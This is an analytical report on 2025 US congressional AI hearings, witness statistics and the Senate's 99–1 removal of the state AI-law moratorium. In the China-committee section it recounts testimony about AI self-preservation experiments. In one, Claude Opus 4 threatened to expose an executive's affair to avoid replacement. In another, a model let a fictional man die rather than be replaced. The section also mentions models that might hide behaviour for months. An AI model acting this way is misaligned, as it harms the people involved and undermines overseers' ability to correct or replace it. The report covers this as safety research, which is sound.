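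Schmidt asked the committee for a small technology council in the White House, ideally led by the vice president, and for heavy investment in the power grid and nuclear fusion. Akin Gump's *House E&C Convenes Hearing on the Future of AI Technology* (2025) reports that Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, wanted a national AI data reserve to hold the government's data for its AI programs. Manish Bhatia of the memory-chip maker Micron wanted support for US chipmaking. The Democrats' witness was David Turk, Biden's deputy energy secretary, who had since moved to Columbia University. He asked Congress to keep its tax credits for clean power. He said repealing them would delay new data centers and cost the average household $140 to $220 a year.

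Schmidt and Turk also raised severe harm, in a few sentences each. Schmidt (2025), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt*, warned that people could use AI to modify pathogens or find unknown software flaws. He suggested "potential regulation focused on liability in extreme cases" and wanted the United States and China to keep talking about shared existential risks such as AI-enabled bioterrorism. Turk (2025), in *One Page Summary of David M. Turk Testimony*, wanted the government's national laboratories to help stop people from using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, and called for both voluntary and mandatory frameworks. Chairman Guthrie gave little attention to either point in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Energy and Commerce Committee Holds Hearing on AI and American Global Competitiveness*, where he spoke of a regulatory environment that "leaves room for innovation"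 and of the energy that AI would need.

### Sam Altman, two years later

The Senate Commerce Committee held its own competitiveness hearing, "Winning the AI Race: Strengthening U.S. Capabilities in Computing and Innovation", on May 8. The committee's new chairman, Ted Cruz, had blocked the Blumenthal–Hawley bill on Section 230 in 2023. In the committee's announcement, *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), he said the hearing would cover how "removing regulatory barriers" could speed up innovation and secure American dominance.

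All four witnesses were company executives. Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD and Brad Smith of Microsoft wanted customers around the world to adopt American technology before they adopted China's. Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, wanted faster permits and more electricity for data centers. The fourth witness was Sam Altman of OpenAI. Tech Policy Press reported that all of them urged a hands-off approach. The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, offered little resistance, saying, "Let's allow these people to do what they do best" (the Senate Commerce Committee's *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership*).

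Altman had not testified to Congress since May 2023, and Fortune (2025) described the lawmakers who questioned him in 2025 as largely friendly and deferential. In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) asked for more chips, data, energy and supercomputers, and promoted Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure project he had announced alongside President Trump. He did not repeat his earlier requests for licensing, tests before release and independent audits. His written statement has one three-sentence paragraph on safety, in which he said that powerful AI would create "new risk areas", without naming any, and that OpenAI tested its models relentlessly.

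Cantwell also asked the four whether the country needed NIST to help develop standards, a milder idea than anything Altman had proposed in 2023. Su, Intrator and Smith said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it", but added that it could be helpful (the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025)).

The change is odd because, if AGI was Altman's reason for wanting licenses, that reason had grown stronger. In 2023 he wanted licenses for AGI, not for the models of the day. In 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029.

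Altman may have decided that an agency would be too slow, or that OpenAI's own testing was enough, but his written statement gives neither explanation. His interests had changed. OpenAI now had more than 500 million weekly users and a joint announcement with a president who opposed such rules, and Vice President Vance had said in Paris that governments should be suspicious when established companies ask for regulation. The statement was short and written for a hearing on computing and supply chains, so it would be unfair to read too much into it. But whatever his private views, Congress could no longer cite him as a witness for licensing.

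### A hearing on regulation itself

On May 21, Guthrie's committee held another AI hearing, "AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership", in its commerce subcommittee. Three witnesses opposed a patchwork of state AI laws. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce warned against copying European regulation, and Marc Bhargava of the venture capital firm General Catalyst argued that start-ups needed a single national standard. Thierer, testifying for the second time in six weeks, wanted Congress to temporarily stop states from regulating AI. The Democrats' witness was Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. She wanted Congress to leave state protections in place as long as it had no federal ones to offer.

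None of the four witnesses came to talk about bioweapons or loss of control, although the measure they were debating would also have affected state laws on those risks. The House passed the measure the next day.

### The China committee hears about loss of control

The most substantial safety testimony of these months came on June 25, at a hearing of the House Select Committee on China, which studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The hearing's title, "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", gave little sign that safety would come up. The committee's transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), begins with the Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, describing a new Cold War and calling for tighter controls on chip exports. Then the senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a clip from *The Matrix*. He told his colleagues they had just seen a rogue AI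 army that had broken free of human control, and said that no AI, American or Chinese, should be released "until we know it is safe".

Three witnesses testified. Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defense think tank, wanted better protection of American technology and faster adoption of AI. He briefly acknowledged the risks but worried more that the country would tie itself "in knots" over them.

Mark Beall had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and now led government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. He said the United States was in two races. One was with China for commercial and military advantage. The other, toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), was humanity's race against time, because people might lose control of what they had built. He asked Congress for a classified program to measure the risks of loss of control and weaponization. He also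 said that if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, the government should consider a narrow dialogue with China about limits that each side could verify.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, testified about an experiment in which the company asked Claude Opus 4, then its newest model, to act as an assistant at a fictional company. Researchers gave the model emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In some runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair to avoid being replaced. Clark said that models from every major AI lab behaved similarly when tested, but that the scenario was extreme and nobody had yet seen this behavior in the real world. The experiment shows that models can act against their users under pressure, but it doesn't measure how often they would do so in ordinary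 use.

Members of both parties asked about this. Krishnamoorthi asked about a second experiment, in which a model let a fictional man die rather than be replaced, and Clark confirmed it. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should worry that his computer could turn on him. Clark said no, because AI companies do this research and publish it. This answer was weak because no federal law required them to do either. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave well for months and then change. Clark said it could. When he added that one of Anthropic's teams would need about a month to check a single model for such hidden behavior, Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

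Peter Wildeford, whose institute had welcomed parts of the AI Action Plan, called this "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". The newsletter writer thezvi quoted him with approval in *Congress Asks Better Questions*. The description is too generous to the testimony, because Bengio, Russell and Amodei had gone into more depth in July 2023, but it is more plausible for the members. In 2023, Blumenthal had taken a warning about human extinction to be about jobs, while two years later representatives asked about deceptive models without much prompting.

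The select committee that heard this testimony can investigate and make recommendations, but it cannot send a bill to the floor.

Anthropic had also changed what it asked for. In 2023, Amodei wanted Congress to require new models to pass safety tests before release. Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, asked for stronger export controls, wider use of AI in government, and money for CAISI to test models for national security risks and for behavior like the blackmail. He praised Anthropic's voluntary testing agreement with NIST, under which the company kept "full autonomy" over whether to release a model. Under questioning, he supported a federal framework based on transparency. Anthropic repeated its warnings with better evidence than in 2023, but its requests now fit easily within the administration's policy.

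### The argument from competition with China

Almost everyone in these hearings agreed that the United States should stay ahead of China, but they disagreed about whether safety rules would make that harder. The case against such rules starts from the claim that somebody will build very powerful AI soon, whatever Congress does. If so, American rules can only influence who gets it first. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, told the China committee that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century and set the rules for everyone else. Schmidt called the American lead fragile and said that China was "out-organizing us as a nation".

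A version of this argument should appeal even to someone who cares only about safety, because a developer can take months to test a model only if it has a long lead. In mid-2025 the American lead was short. Anthropic evaluated DeepSeek's original R1 and a May 2025 update, and Clark reported that on some tests relevant to national security, each was about six months behind the American frontier when it was released. A licensing process that delayed every new American model by six months could erase that lead.

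The model that caught up would also have weaker safeguards. Anthropic asked several models 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons that experts had rated as concerning. The updated R1 refused 4, while two Claude 4 models refused 12 and 13. This evidence gives people who fear AI-assisted bioweapons good reason to want American companies to lead, and to be wary of rules that would bind only those companies.

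Clark's own figures weaken this conclusion, though he did not point this out. On a set of tests about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, the updated R1 scored about 22 out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than 80. American models were therefore better at the dangerous parts of biology, although R1 beat them on the hardest questions from one weaponization test. The Claude 4 models also let about half of the 24 questions through. If the most capable models are American, the most serious dangers will usually appear in American products first, and staying ahead does not remove them. All of these numbers come from a company testing a competitor and would be more convincing from CAISI.

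Beall gave another reply, based on his idea of two races. He argued that winning the race against China is no use if the winner then loses control of the system. This is correct, but it will only persuade someone who already believes that superintelligence may arrive soon and be hard to control. Mahnken evidently gave little weight to this. He suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about risk, which does not fit well with Toner's 2024 testimony that China was imposing its own AI rules.

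Beall also pointed out that a lead depends on the speed of both countries. The United States could take time over safety and still keep its lead if it slowed China down, above all by denying it advanced chips. He cited an estimate that smugglers had taken 100,000 such chips, worth about $2 billion, into China in the previous year. Stopping the smuggling might preserve more of the lead than a testing requirement would take away. Mahnken supported export controls but doubted they would be enough in the long run, because Chinese companies would learn to make better chips themselves.

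Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, thought safety and speed were conflicting values, and asked Clark how much safety would slow AI development. Clark said there had been no trade-off so far. He argued that people buy cars because they trust the seat belts and airbags, and that American firms could compete on safety in AI as they do in cars. The comparison is weak, because manufacturers put seat belts in every new American car only after federal rules required it. A seat belt also protects the customer who pays for it, whereas the victims of an AI-assisted bioweapon would mostly be people who had never bought anything from the AI company, so market pressure will protect them less.

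Beall also argued that a laissez-faire approach to nuclear energy may have led to an accident, which then led to so much regulation that the country lost most of the benefit. He said sensible rules now could prevent the same overreaction to AI. Clark made a similar prediction. But the federal government had licensed nuclear reactors for decades before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, so nuclear power is a poor example of laissez-faire. It better supports the claim that one accident can turn the public against a technology even when regulators are in place.

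The argument from competition is strong against a license that could delay every release by months, but weak against a duty to report the results of tests that companies already run, which takes little time. Anthropic voluntarily let NIST test its models before release and remained one of the leading developers. But NIST could not stop a release, so the arrangement gives little idea of how much a binding test would burden developers. Witnesses on both sides in 2025 tended to talk about "regulation" or "guardrails" in general, so each could be right about the kind of rule they had in mind.

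### Chatbots and children

Hawley held a very different hearing, "Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots", on September 16 in the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime, which he now chaired. Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine testified about their teenage sons, who died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots from Character.AI and OpenAI respectively. A mother from Texas, testifying as Jane Doe, described how her son had begun harming himself. The parents wanted Congress to protect minors and make the companies answer for such harm in court. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, asked for age checks and limits on companion chatbots for minors. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association asked for more independent research and a ban on chatbots that pose as licensed therapists.

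This testimony was about terrible harm, but not the dangers from weapons or a loss of human control over AI that Bengio and Amodei had described. Counting it with theirs would overstate how much testimony Congress heard about those dangers in 2025. The hearing still matters here because Hawley, a Republican chairman in a Republican Senate, gave all of it to critics of the AI companies when his party's leadership and the White House wanted fewer rules.

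### Counting the witnesses

A handful of well-known hearings can give a misleading picture, but Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI) publishes a broader count in the AI Index, its yearly collection of statistics. According to the appendix to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), staff searched the titles and descriptions of hearings for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "algorithm", confirmed by hand that AI was the main subject, and recorded every appearance by a witness. They found 425 appearances at 107 hearings from 2017 on. Someone who testifies twice counts twice, as Thierer would for April and May, and the count excludes testimony about AI at hearings on other subjects.

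Committees heard 18 witnesses at AI hearings in 2022 and 131 in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. The number fell in 2024 and rose again to 102 in 2025. Stanford HAI's chapter *Policy and Governance* (2026) reports these counts and also sorts the witnesses by sector. This report adds the party in control of each chamber for comparison.

| Congress | House majority | Senate majority | Academia | Industry | Government | Other |
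|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–2018) | Republican | Republican | 26% | 13% | 35% | 26% |
| 116th (2019–2020) | Democratic | Republican | 35% | 19% | 17% | 30% |
| 117th (2021–2022) | Democratic | Democratic | 19% | 28% | 25% | 28% |
| 118th (2023–2024) | Republican | Democratic | 25% | 27% | 15% | 33% |
| 119th (2025 only) | Republican | Republican | 15% | 37% | 10% | 38% |

Industry was the second-largest group of witnesses in the 119th Congress, one percentage point behind "other", a mixed category that includes nonprofits and civil society groups. Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group, which is true only if "other" is excluded.

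The change looks smaller in numbers of witnesses than in percentages. The 2025 witnesses included about 15 academics, 38 people from industry, 10 from government and 39 others. Stanford HAI gives no total for the 118th Congress. Subtracting 2025 and a rough figure for the quiet years before 2023 from the 425 appearances leaves about 210, or 105 a year. On that estimate, an average year in the 118th had about 26 academics, 28 people from industry, 16 from government and 35 others. An error of 20 in the total would change the number of academics by only two or three a year.

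Committees heard from about eleven fewer academics and about ten more people from industry in 2025 than in an average year of the previous Congress. A typical hearing has four witnesses, so 102 witnesses amount to roughly 26 hearings. The change is real, but most of it would have disappeared if the chairs of five or six committees had each invited two professors instead of two executives.

Academia's share had also moved before. It fell by 16 points between the 116th and 117th Congresses, which is more than the drop in 2025, and then recovered some of the loss. There were far fewer AI hearings in those years, so a few invitations could swing the percentages even more. The figure for the 119th Congress covers only its first year, and the hearings of 2026 could change it. (The appendix dates the end of the count to January 30, 2025, which must be a misprint, probably for 2026.)

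### What a witness's employer does not reveal

None of this measures safety testimony, because a witness's affiliation is an unreliable guide to whether they will warn about AI. In 2025, Bengio and Altman roughly fit the pattern of academics giving warnings and companies playing them down, but many others did not. Clark worked for an AI company and gave the most detailed safety evidence of the year. An academic may think regulation would do more harm than good, or study a subject such as crop yields that has nothing to do with severe harm.

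The "other" category is even less informative. Thierer and Kak both worked for nonprofits and gave opposite advice at the same hearing. Chilson and Slocum, whom opposing parties had invited, did the same on April 1. Beall would also count as "other," as presumably would the parents who testified in September. A rise from 33% to 38% could mean more free-market think tanks, more safety advocates, more bereaved families, or some mix of the three.

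Some witnesses fit more than one category. Turk had a post at Columbia, but he had spent the previous four years in government and testified mainly from that experience. Schmidt became rich and famous at Google but testified as the chair of a nonprofit that works on technology and national security. Researchers could reasonably classify either man differently, and because only about 15 academics testified all year, a few such decisions can noticeably affect the counts.

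Of the 20 witnesses at the hearings of April 9, May 8, May 21, June 25 and September 16, 2025, Clark and Beall made severe harm central to their testimony, and Schmidt and Turk raised it in passing. In Blumenthal's six hearings, five of 21 witnesses made it central and two more discussed it. Neither set of hearings is a fair sample of its Congress, and Blumenthal chose his subject partly to hear such evidence. Still, the hearings suggest that safety testimony became scarcer in 2025 and moved to a committee on China, where it shared time with export controls.

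### Why the lists changed

Stanford HAI suggests that companies testify more because they now release most of the leading AI models and build most of the infrastructure, which makes them more relevant to committees and gives them more reason to take part. The figures partly support this. Industry's share of witnesses grew from 13% in the 115th Congress to 28% in the 117th, long before the turn to deregulation, but stayed flat in the 118th. The subjects of the 2025 hearings also favored companies, since a committee that wants to know how much electricity data centers need will naturally ask someone who builds them. But this does not explain why committees chose those subjects, or why they stopped covering pre-release testing, on which companies are just as expert.

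DeepSeek helps explain the choice of subjects. R1 came out in January 2025, and within five months a House subcommittee had held a hearing about it and Schmidt, Clark, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had all used DeepSeek to make a point about China. It probably made the race feel closer, but the argument about the race was older, and Leach found it throughout the 2023 hearings. Clark also used DeepSeek to argue for more spending on safety testing, because it was a capable Chinese model with few safeguards.

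The influence of the White House is harder to isolate. Trump ordered agencies to pursue AI dominance in January, Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in February, and by April House committees were using much the same language. But Cruz had opposed new AI rules well before Trump returned, and Cantwell, who had no reason to please the president, also wanted faster exports. The administration's position is more visible in what witnesses asked for than in who they were. Clark testified three weeks after the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute. He asked for more money for the renamed center and its voluntary tests, but not for the mandatory tests his company had wanted in 2023.

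Party control fits the figures poorly, although it is the most obvious explanation because Republicans took the Senate in January 2025. Republicans also held both chambers in the 115th Congress, with Trump as president, when academics made up 26% of witnesses and industry 13%. Academia's share then fell steeply in the 117th Congress, when Democrats gained the Senate and controlled both chambers. These figures do not support the explanation, but they cannot rule it out because few witnesses testified in those years (only five in 2017).

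Republicans controlled the House in both 2023–2024 and 2025, so a change in its witness lists cannot be due to a change of party. A breakdown of each Congress's sector shares by chamber would settle whether the lists changed, but Stanford HAI does not give one, which leaves individual hearings as the evidence. In June 2023, the House Science Committee heard CSET's executive director raise the idea of a licensing agency. In April 2025, a subcommittee of the same committee heard Thierer at its hearing on DeepSeek. The Republican House had also produced a cautious bipartisan report on AI as recently as December 2024. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that attitudes among House Republicans shifted without any change of majority.

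Party control probably did matter in the Senate. Since 2017, the House has heard about two thirds of all witnesses at AI hearings, but on general AI governance it has heard 60 witnesses and the Senate 53. Governance has therefore made up a much larger share of the Senate's AI hearings than of the House's. Democrats could no longer call those hearings after they lost control of the Senate.

The witness lists in 2025 depended on who took over as chair. Blumenthal's subcommittee, which had heard Altman, Amodei, Bengio, Russell, Toner and Saunders, passed to Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, who took up AI-generated deepfakes in May. The Commerce Committee passed to Cruz, who announced a hearing on removing regulatory barriers and filled the witness list with executives. Guthrie based a hearing on a book talk he had enjoyed. Hawley, a Republican serving under the same president, invited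 grieving parents and none of the companies they blamed.

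## The moratorium on state AI laws and the 99–1 vote

In 2025, the committees that Guthrie and Cruz chaired also wrote a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Congress had passed no law on severe harm from AI, so any requirement that AI companies test their models or report accidents would probably come from a state. In 2024, California's legislature had passed a safety bill for advanced models by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Wiener called the moratorium "truly gross", according to Fortune (2025).

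### The House text

House Republicans put the moratorium in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget bill that carried President Trump's tax cuts. The text, reproduced in the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025), would have barred state and local governments from enforcing, for ten years after enactment, any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce.

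The moratorium defined an automated decision system as any process that used machine learning, statistics or data analysis to produce a score, classification or recommendation that materially influenced or replaced a human decision. It therefore covered systems ranging from frontier models to the software some landlords use to set rents. It also barred states from enforcing laws on these systems that were already in force.

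*Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) lists the exceptions to it. Thierer had testified for a moratorium the day before the House vote. States could still have enforced laws whose main purpose and effect was to make AI easier to deploy, or to speed up permits and similar procedures for it. They could also have held AI to requirements that federal law imposed, or that applied equally to other technology doing a comparable job. A state could therefore have sued a company for deceiving customers through a chatbot, as it could for deceiving them by telephone. But it almost certainly could not have required developers to test whether their models help people build biological weapons, because no comparable technology faces such a test.

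Shortly before passage, Republicans also exempted laws with criminal penalties. A committee spokesperson said this would protect enforcement against child sexual abuse material, according to *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, a report from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on Guthrie's committee, called the moratorium a "giveaway to big tech" and tried to delete it at the markup on May 14, but failed. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, also failed to remove it in the Rules Committee, which controls what the House may vote on. The full House therefore voted only on the whole budget bill, passing it 215–214 on May 22. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill but later said she was "100 percent opposed" to the moratorium, as Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Parliamentarian Rules in Favor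 of AI Moratorium* (2025) reported. The close vote was about Trump's budget, and nobody knows how the House would have voted on the moratorium alone.

### The Byrd rule and the Senate rewrite

Supporters chose a budget bill because they lacked the votes for an ordinary one. Republicans held 53 Senate seats, short of the 60 votes that most bills need, but reconciliation lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. The Byrd rule keeps other legislation out of this process. A provision breaks the rule if it does not change federal spending or revenue, or if the change is "merely incidental" to some other aim. It may still be allowed if it is a necessary term or condition of something that does affect the budget. Any senator can object to a provision, and the presiding officer then rules on the advice of the nonpartisan parliamentarian. The Senate needs 60 votes to waive the rule.

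The House had paired the moratorium with $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernize government computer systems with AI. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had co-chaired the House's AI task force, called the moratorium "a necessary term and condition" of that spending. This was hard to believe, since the department could buy software whether or not states regulated AI. An article in Lawfare compared the moratorium with a proposed increase in the federal minimum wage in 2021. The Congressional Budget Office had found that the increase would substantially affect the budget, but the parliamentarian advised that those effects were merely incidental. The moratorium's link to federal spending was much weaker.

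Cruz's committee released a new version on June 5, and an aide said the Byrd rule had prompted the change, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025). The new version would add $500 million for AI infrastructure to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet. States that wanted the new money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Tying the restriction to federal spending made a favorable ruling more likely, according to Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025). The parliamentarian approved this version on June 21.

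The senators then argued about how much money a state would lose by refusing the moratorium. BEAD already had $42.45 billion, and Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) reported that the June text let the Commerce Department take back grants from states that did not comply. Cruz said that only the new $500 million was at stake. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, replied in the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025) that he was holding the full $42 billion "hostage". Arnold and Bullock, two lawyers at LawAI, thought courts would probably agree with Cantwell's reading (*Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, 2025).

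Whether the moratorium would work depended on how much money states stood to lose. Shared equally among the 56 states and territories in the program, $500 million comes to about $9 million each, while $42.45 billion comes to about $760 million each. California could easily have gone without $9 million to keep its AI laws, but few states would have given up $760 million.

Senators said the parliamentarian had reopened her review and asked for a rewrite (Axios, *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review*, 2025). On June 27 she approved the provision on condition that it cover only the new $500 million (Axios, *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause*, 2025). Cruz said "The issue is settled" in the Senate Commerce Committee's collection of endorsements, *ICYMI*.

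As of June 30, Arnold and Bullock thought the text still applied to the older funding. They also pointed out that it prohibited participating states from enforcing their AI laws, rather than just letting the government withhold a grant. A company could probably have used that prohibition to block a state law in court, as airlines had done under a similar federal law. They argued that the prohibition was no longer a grant condition, because it gave rights to companies that had no part in the grant agreement.

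The Byrd rule had forced Cruz to turn a national ban into an offer that, by his reading, states could refuse. The change gave Republicans a new reason to object, because it put popular rural broadband grants at risk. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) listed that risk among their complaints, along with their wish to keep AI laws that their states had already passed.

### The patchwork argument and the replies

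Supporters mainly argued that a company selling AI across the country could face 50 different sets of rules. Altman told Cruz in May that it was "very difficult to imagine" how OpenAI would comply with them. Frazier and Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, most of them in the states. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, said that AI operates across state borders and that the Constitution gives the federal government authority over interstate commerce.

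The figure of 1,000 overstates the problem. Thierer referred to "over 1,000 AI-related laws" in the R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, but most of these were bills, and most bills fail. Stanford researchers cited by The Markup counted 131 AI laws in 43 states since 2016. Laws can also differ without conflicting. Frazier and Thierer gave the example of two pending safety bills, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and one in Illinois, which would require reports and outside audits. A company could comply with both, though it would cost more than complying with one.

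Supporters said a patchwork of state laws would hurt small firms most. Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, argued in the House markup that large companies could afford to comply with it but small innovative ones could not. This is plausible for state laws on hiring or lending software, which many small businesses sell or use. It is a poor argument against the RAISE Act, because the version that New York's legislature passed that June covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation to train frontier models. Large companies also wanted the moratorium. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) called it the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other major technology companies. *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (Morgan and Shepardson, 2025) reported that Google and OpenAI also wanted Congress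 to take AI regulation out of the states' hands.

The US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers and the Club for Growth, a conservative group, also backed Cruz. So did Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, whose state had passed a broad AI law. Commerce Secretary Lutnick argued that a single national standard would keep the country ahead of its adversaries. But the bill contained no such standard, which became the opponents' best argument.

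In StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement*, Eric Null of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said he might accept preemption alongside a good federal law, but called it "completely unreasonable" to remove state rules on the mere promise of one. Sean Heather of the Chamber of Commerce had told the House in May that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI by themselves. That comparison supports Null's argument, because the European Union has its own AI law.

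Frazier and Thierer replied that general laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products would still apply, and that Congress had limited state rules before without replacing them. In 1978 it stopped states from regulating airline fares and routes, in 1996 from blocking companies that wanted to offer telecommunications services, and in 1998 from imposing discriminatory taxes on online commerce. Federal standards for medicines can also override state ones.

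These precedents are weaker on safety. The Federal Aviation Administration went on regulating aircraft safety after Congress freed airlines to set their fares, and the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines before anyone can sell them. No federal agency had comparable power over frontier models. The 1998 law is a closer parallel, but it limited taxes rather than rules against physical harm. General laws would still let victims sue an AI company after an accident, but would not necessarily require the company to test a model beforehand.

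Obernolte hoped the moratorium would not need to last ten years, and saw it as a way to get a federal law passed. He said that state legislators had resisted a national privacy law in 2024 because they felt "a creative ownership over their frameworks", and that the more AI laws states passed, the more they would resist a federal one.

Marsha Blackburn drew the opposite lesson from the same history, saying at a May hearing on deepfakes that Congress could not call for a moratorium until it had passed a preemptive law of its own. She and Obernolte disagreed about whether a moratorium would make Congress more likely to act. A moratorium would have reduced resistance from the states, as he hoped, but it would also have given AI companies most of what they wanted from a federal law, leaving them less reason to accept new duties in exchange. Blackburn's position was safer for anyone who doubted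 that Congress would pass a law within ten years, and Congress's record in 2023 and 2024 justified that doubt.

She also had state laws to protect. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which Nashville's music industry had championed, restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. Parents whose children had died after online harms also wrote to lawmakers. Megan Garcia, who would testify to Hawley's subcommittee that September, warned in a letter that the moratorium would let AI companies sell dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

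State officials objected to losing their power to regulate AI, whatever they thought of the technology. Forty attorneys general signed a letter against the moratorium, as did more than 260 state legislators from all 50 states. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, who was Trump's press secretary in his first term, led a group of 17 Republican governors who asked Congress to drop it. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, opposed it as federal overreach, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

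*State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) argues that barring states from regulating a whole field, with no federal rules to replace theirs, strained the constitutional limits on preemption. Frazier and Thierer saw the moratorium as an ordinary use of Congress's power over interstate commerce. The Senate version largely avoided this question if states could really turn down the federal money.

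### The Cruz–Blackburn compromise

On Sunday, June 29, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on new language that cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted several kinds of state law, including laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive business practices and the use of a person's name, image or voice. But it exempted these laws only if they addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI models and systems.

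In *The AI Moratorium*, an analysis LawAI published that night, Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded that the exemption would probably fail to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies, and a court could easily call that disproportionate. They thought the phrase might even endanger general laws on data protection or facial recognition that the earlier text had spared.

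Thierer disagreed, and thought critics were trying to scare people with imaginary loopholes. He thought states would more likely abuse the exemption to regulate AI under another name. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute also thought the new language made Blackburn's laws safer. Courts might have agreed with them, since "undue" and "disproportionate" are open to interpretation. But Thierer wrote that the list of exemptions clarified "what was already true", because the moratorium had never applied to general laws. If so, Blackburn had gained little beyond the shorter term, and a law aimed at AI voice cloning was still in doubt.

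The deal lasted about a day. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts how advocacy groups sent LawAI's analysis to Senate leaders on Monday, while the conservative activists Steve Bannon and Mike Davis reportedly called Blackburn's office. Davis had been urging viewers of Bannon's show to phone their senators about what he called "AI amnesty", according to the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). More than 130 organizations objected to the burden test, saying it gave technology companies a way to challenge nearly any state law in court. Their statement appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, a list of opponents that Cantwell's side compiled.

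Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already filed an amendment to delete the whole provision. On Monday night Blackburn dropped the compromise and joined Cantwell in offering such an amendment, co-sponsored by Markey and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican. "This provision could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives," Blackburn said in a statement (printed in full in Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*).

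Cruz told the Senate that outside interests had killed an agreement that protected children and artists. He blamed China, Governor Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "transgender groups", among others, but not the Republican governors and attorneys general who had also opposed him. He said Trump had called the deal "terrific" the night before. According to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025), Trump's technology advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, supported the pause on state laws, but Trump himself never said anything specific about it.

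### How much opposition the vote measured

The Senate voted early on July 1, during an all-night session on amendments to the budget bill. The Senate Press Gallery's log of the session, *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025), records that Cruz spoke at 4:04 a.m., voting began at 4:09, and the Senate adopted Blackburn's amendment 99–1 at 4:24. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep the provision, and Cruz voted to remove it. The amendment also deleted the $500 million. Later that day, the Senate passed the rest of the bill 51–50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie.

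Hung calls the result "a clear rejection" of the moratorium, but the moratorium had much more support only hours before. If all 47 Democrats voted to delete the provision, four Republicans had to join them, because an amendment fails on a tie. After Blackburn changed her mind, a reporter counted three likely Republican opponents, and Cruz still hoped to save the provision. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* quotes him as saying, "The night is young." Public statements suggest there were five opponents, since Blackburn, Collins, Hawley, Paul and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had all criticized the moratorium or helped to remove it. Their votes would have made the result 52–48.

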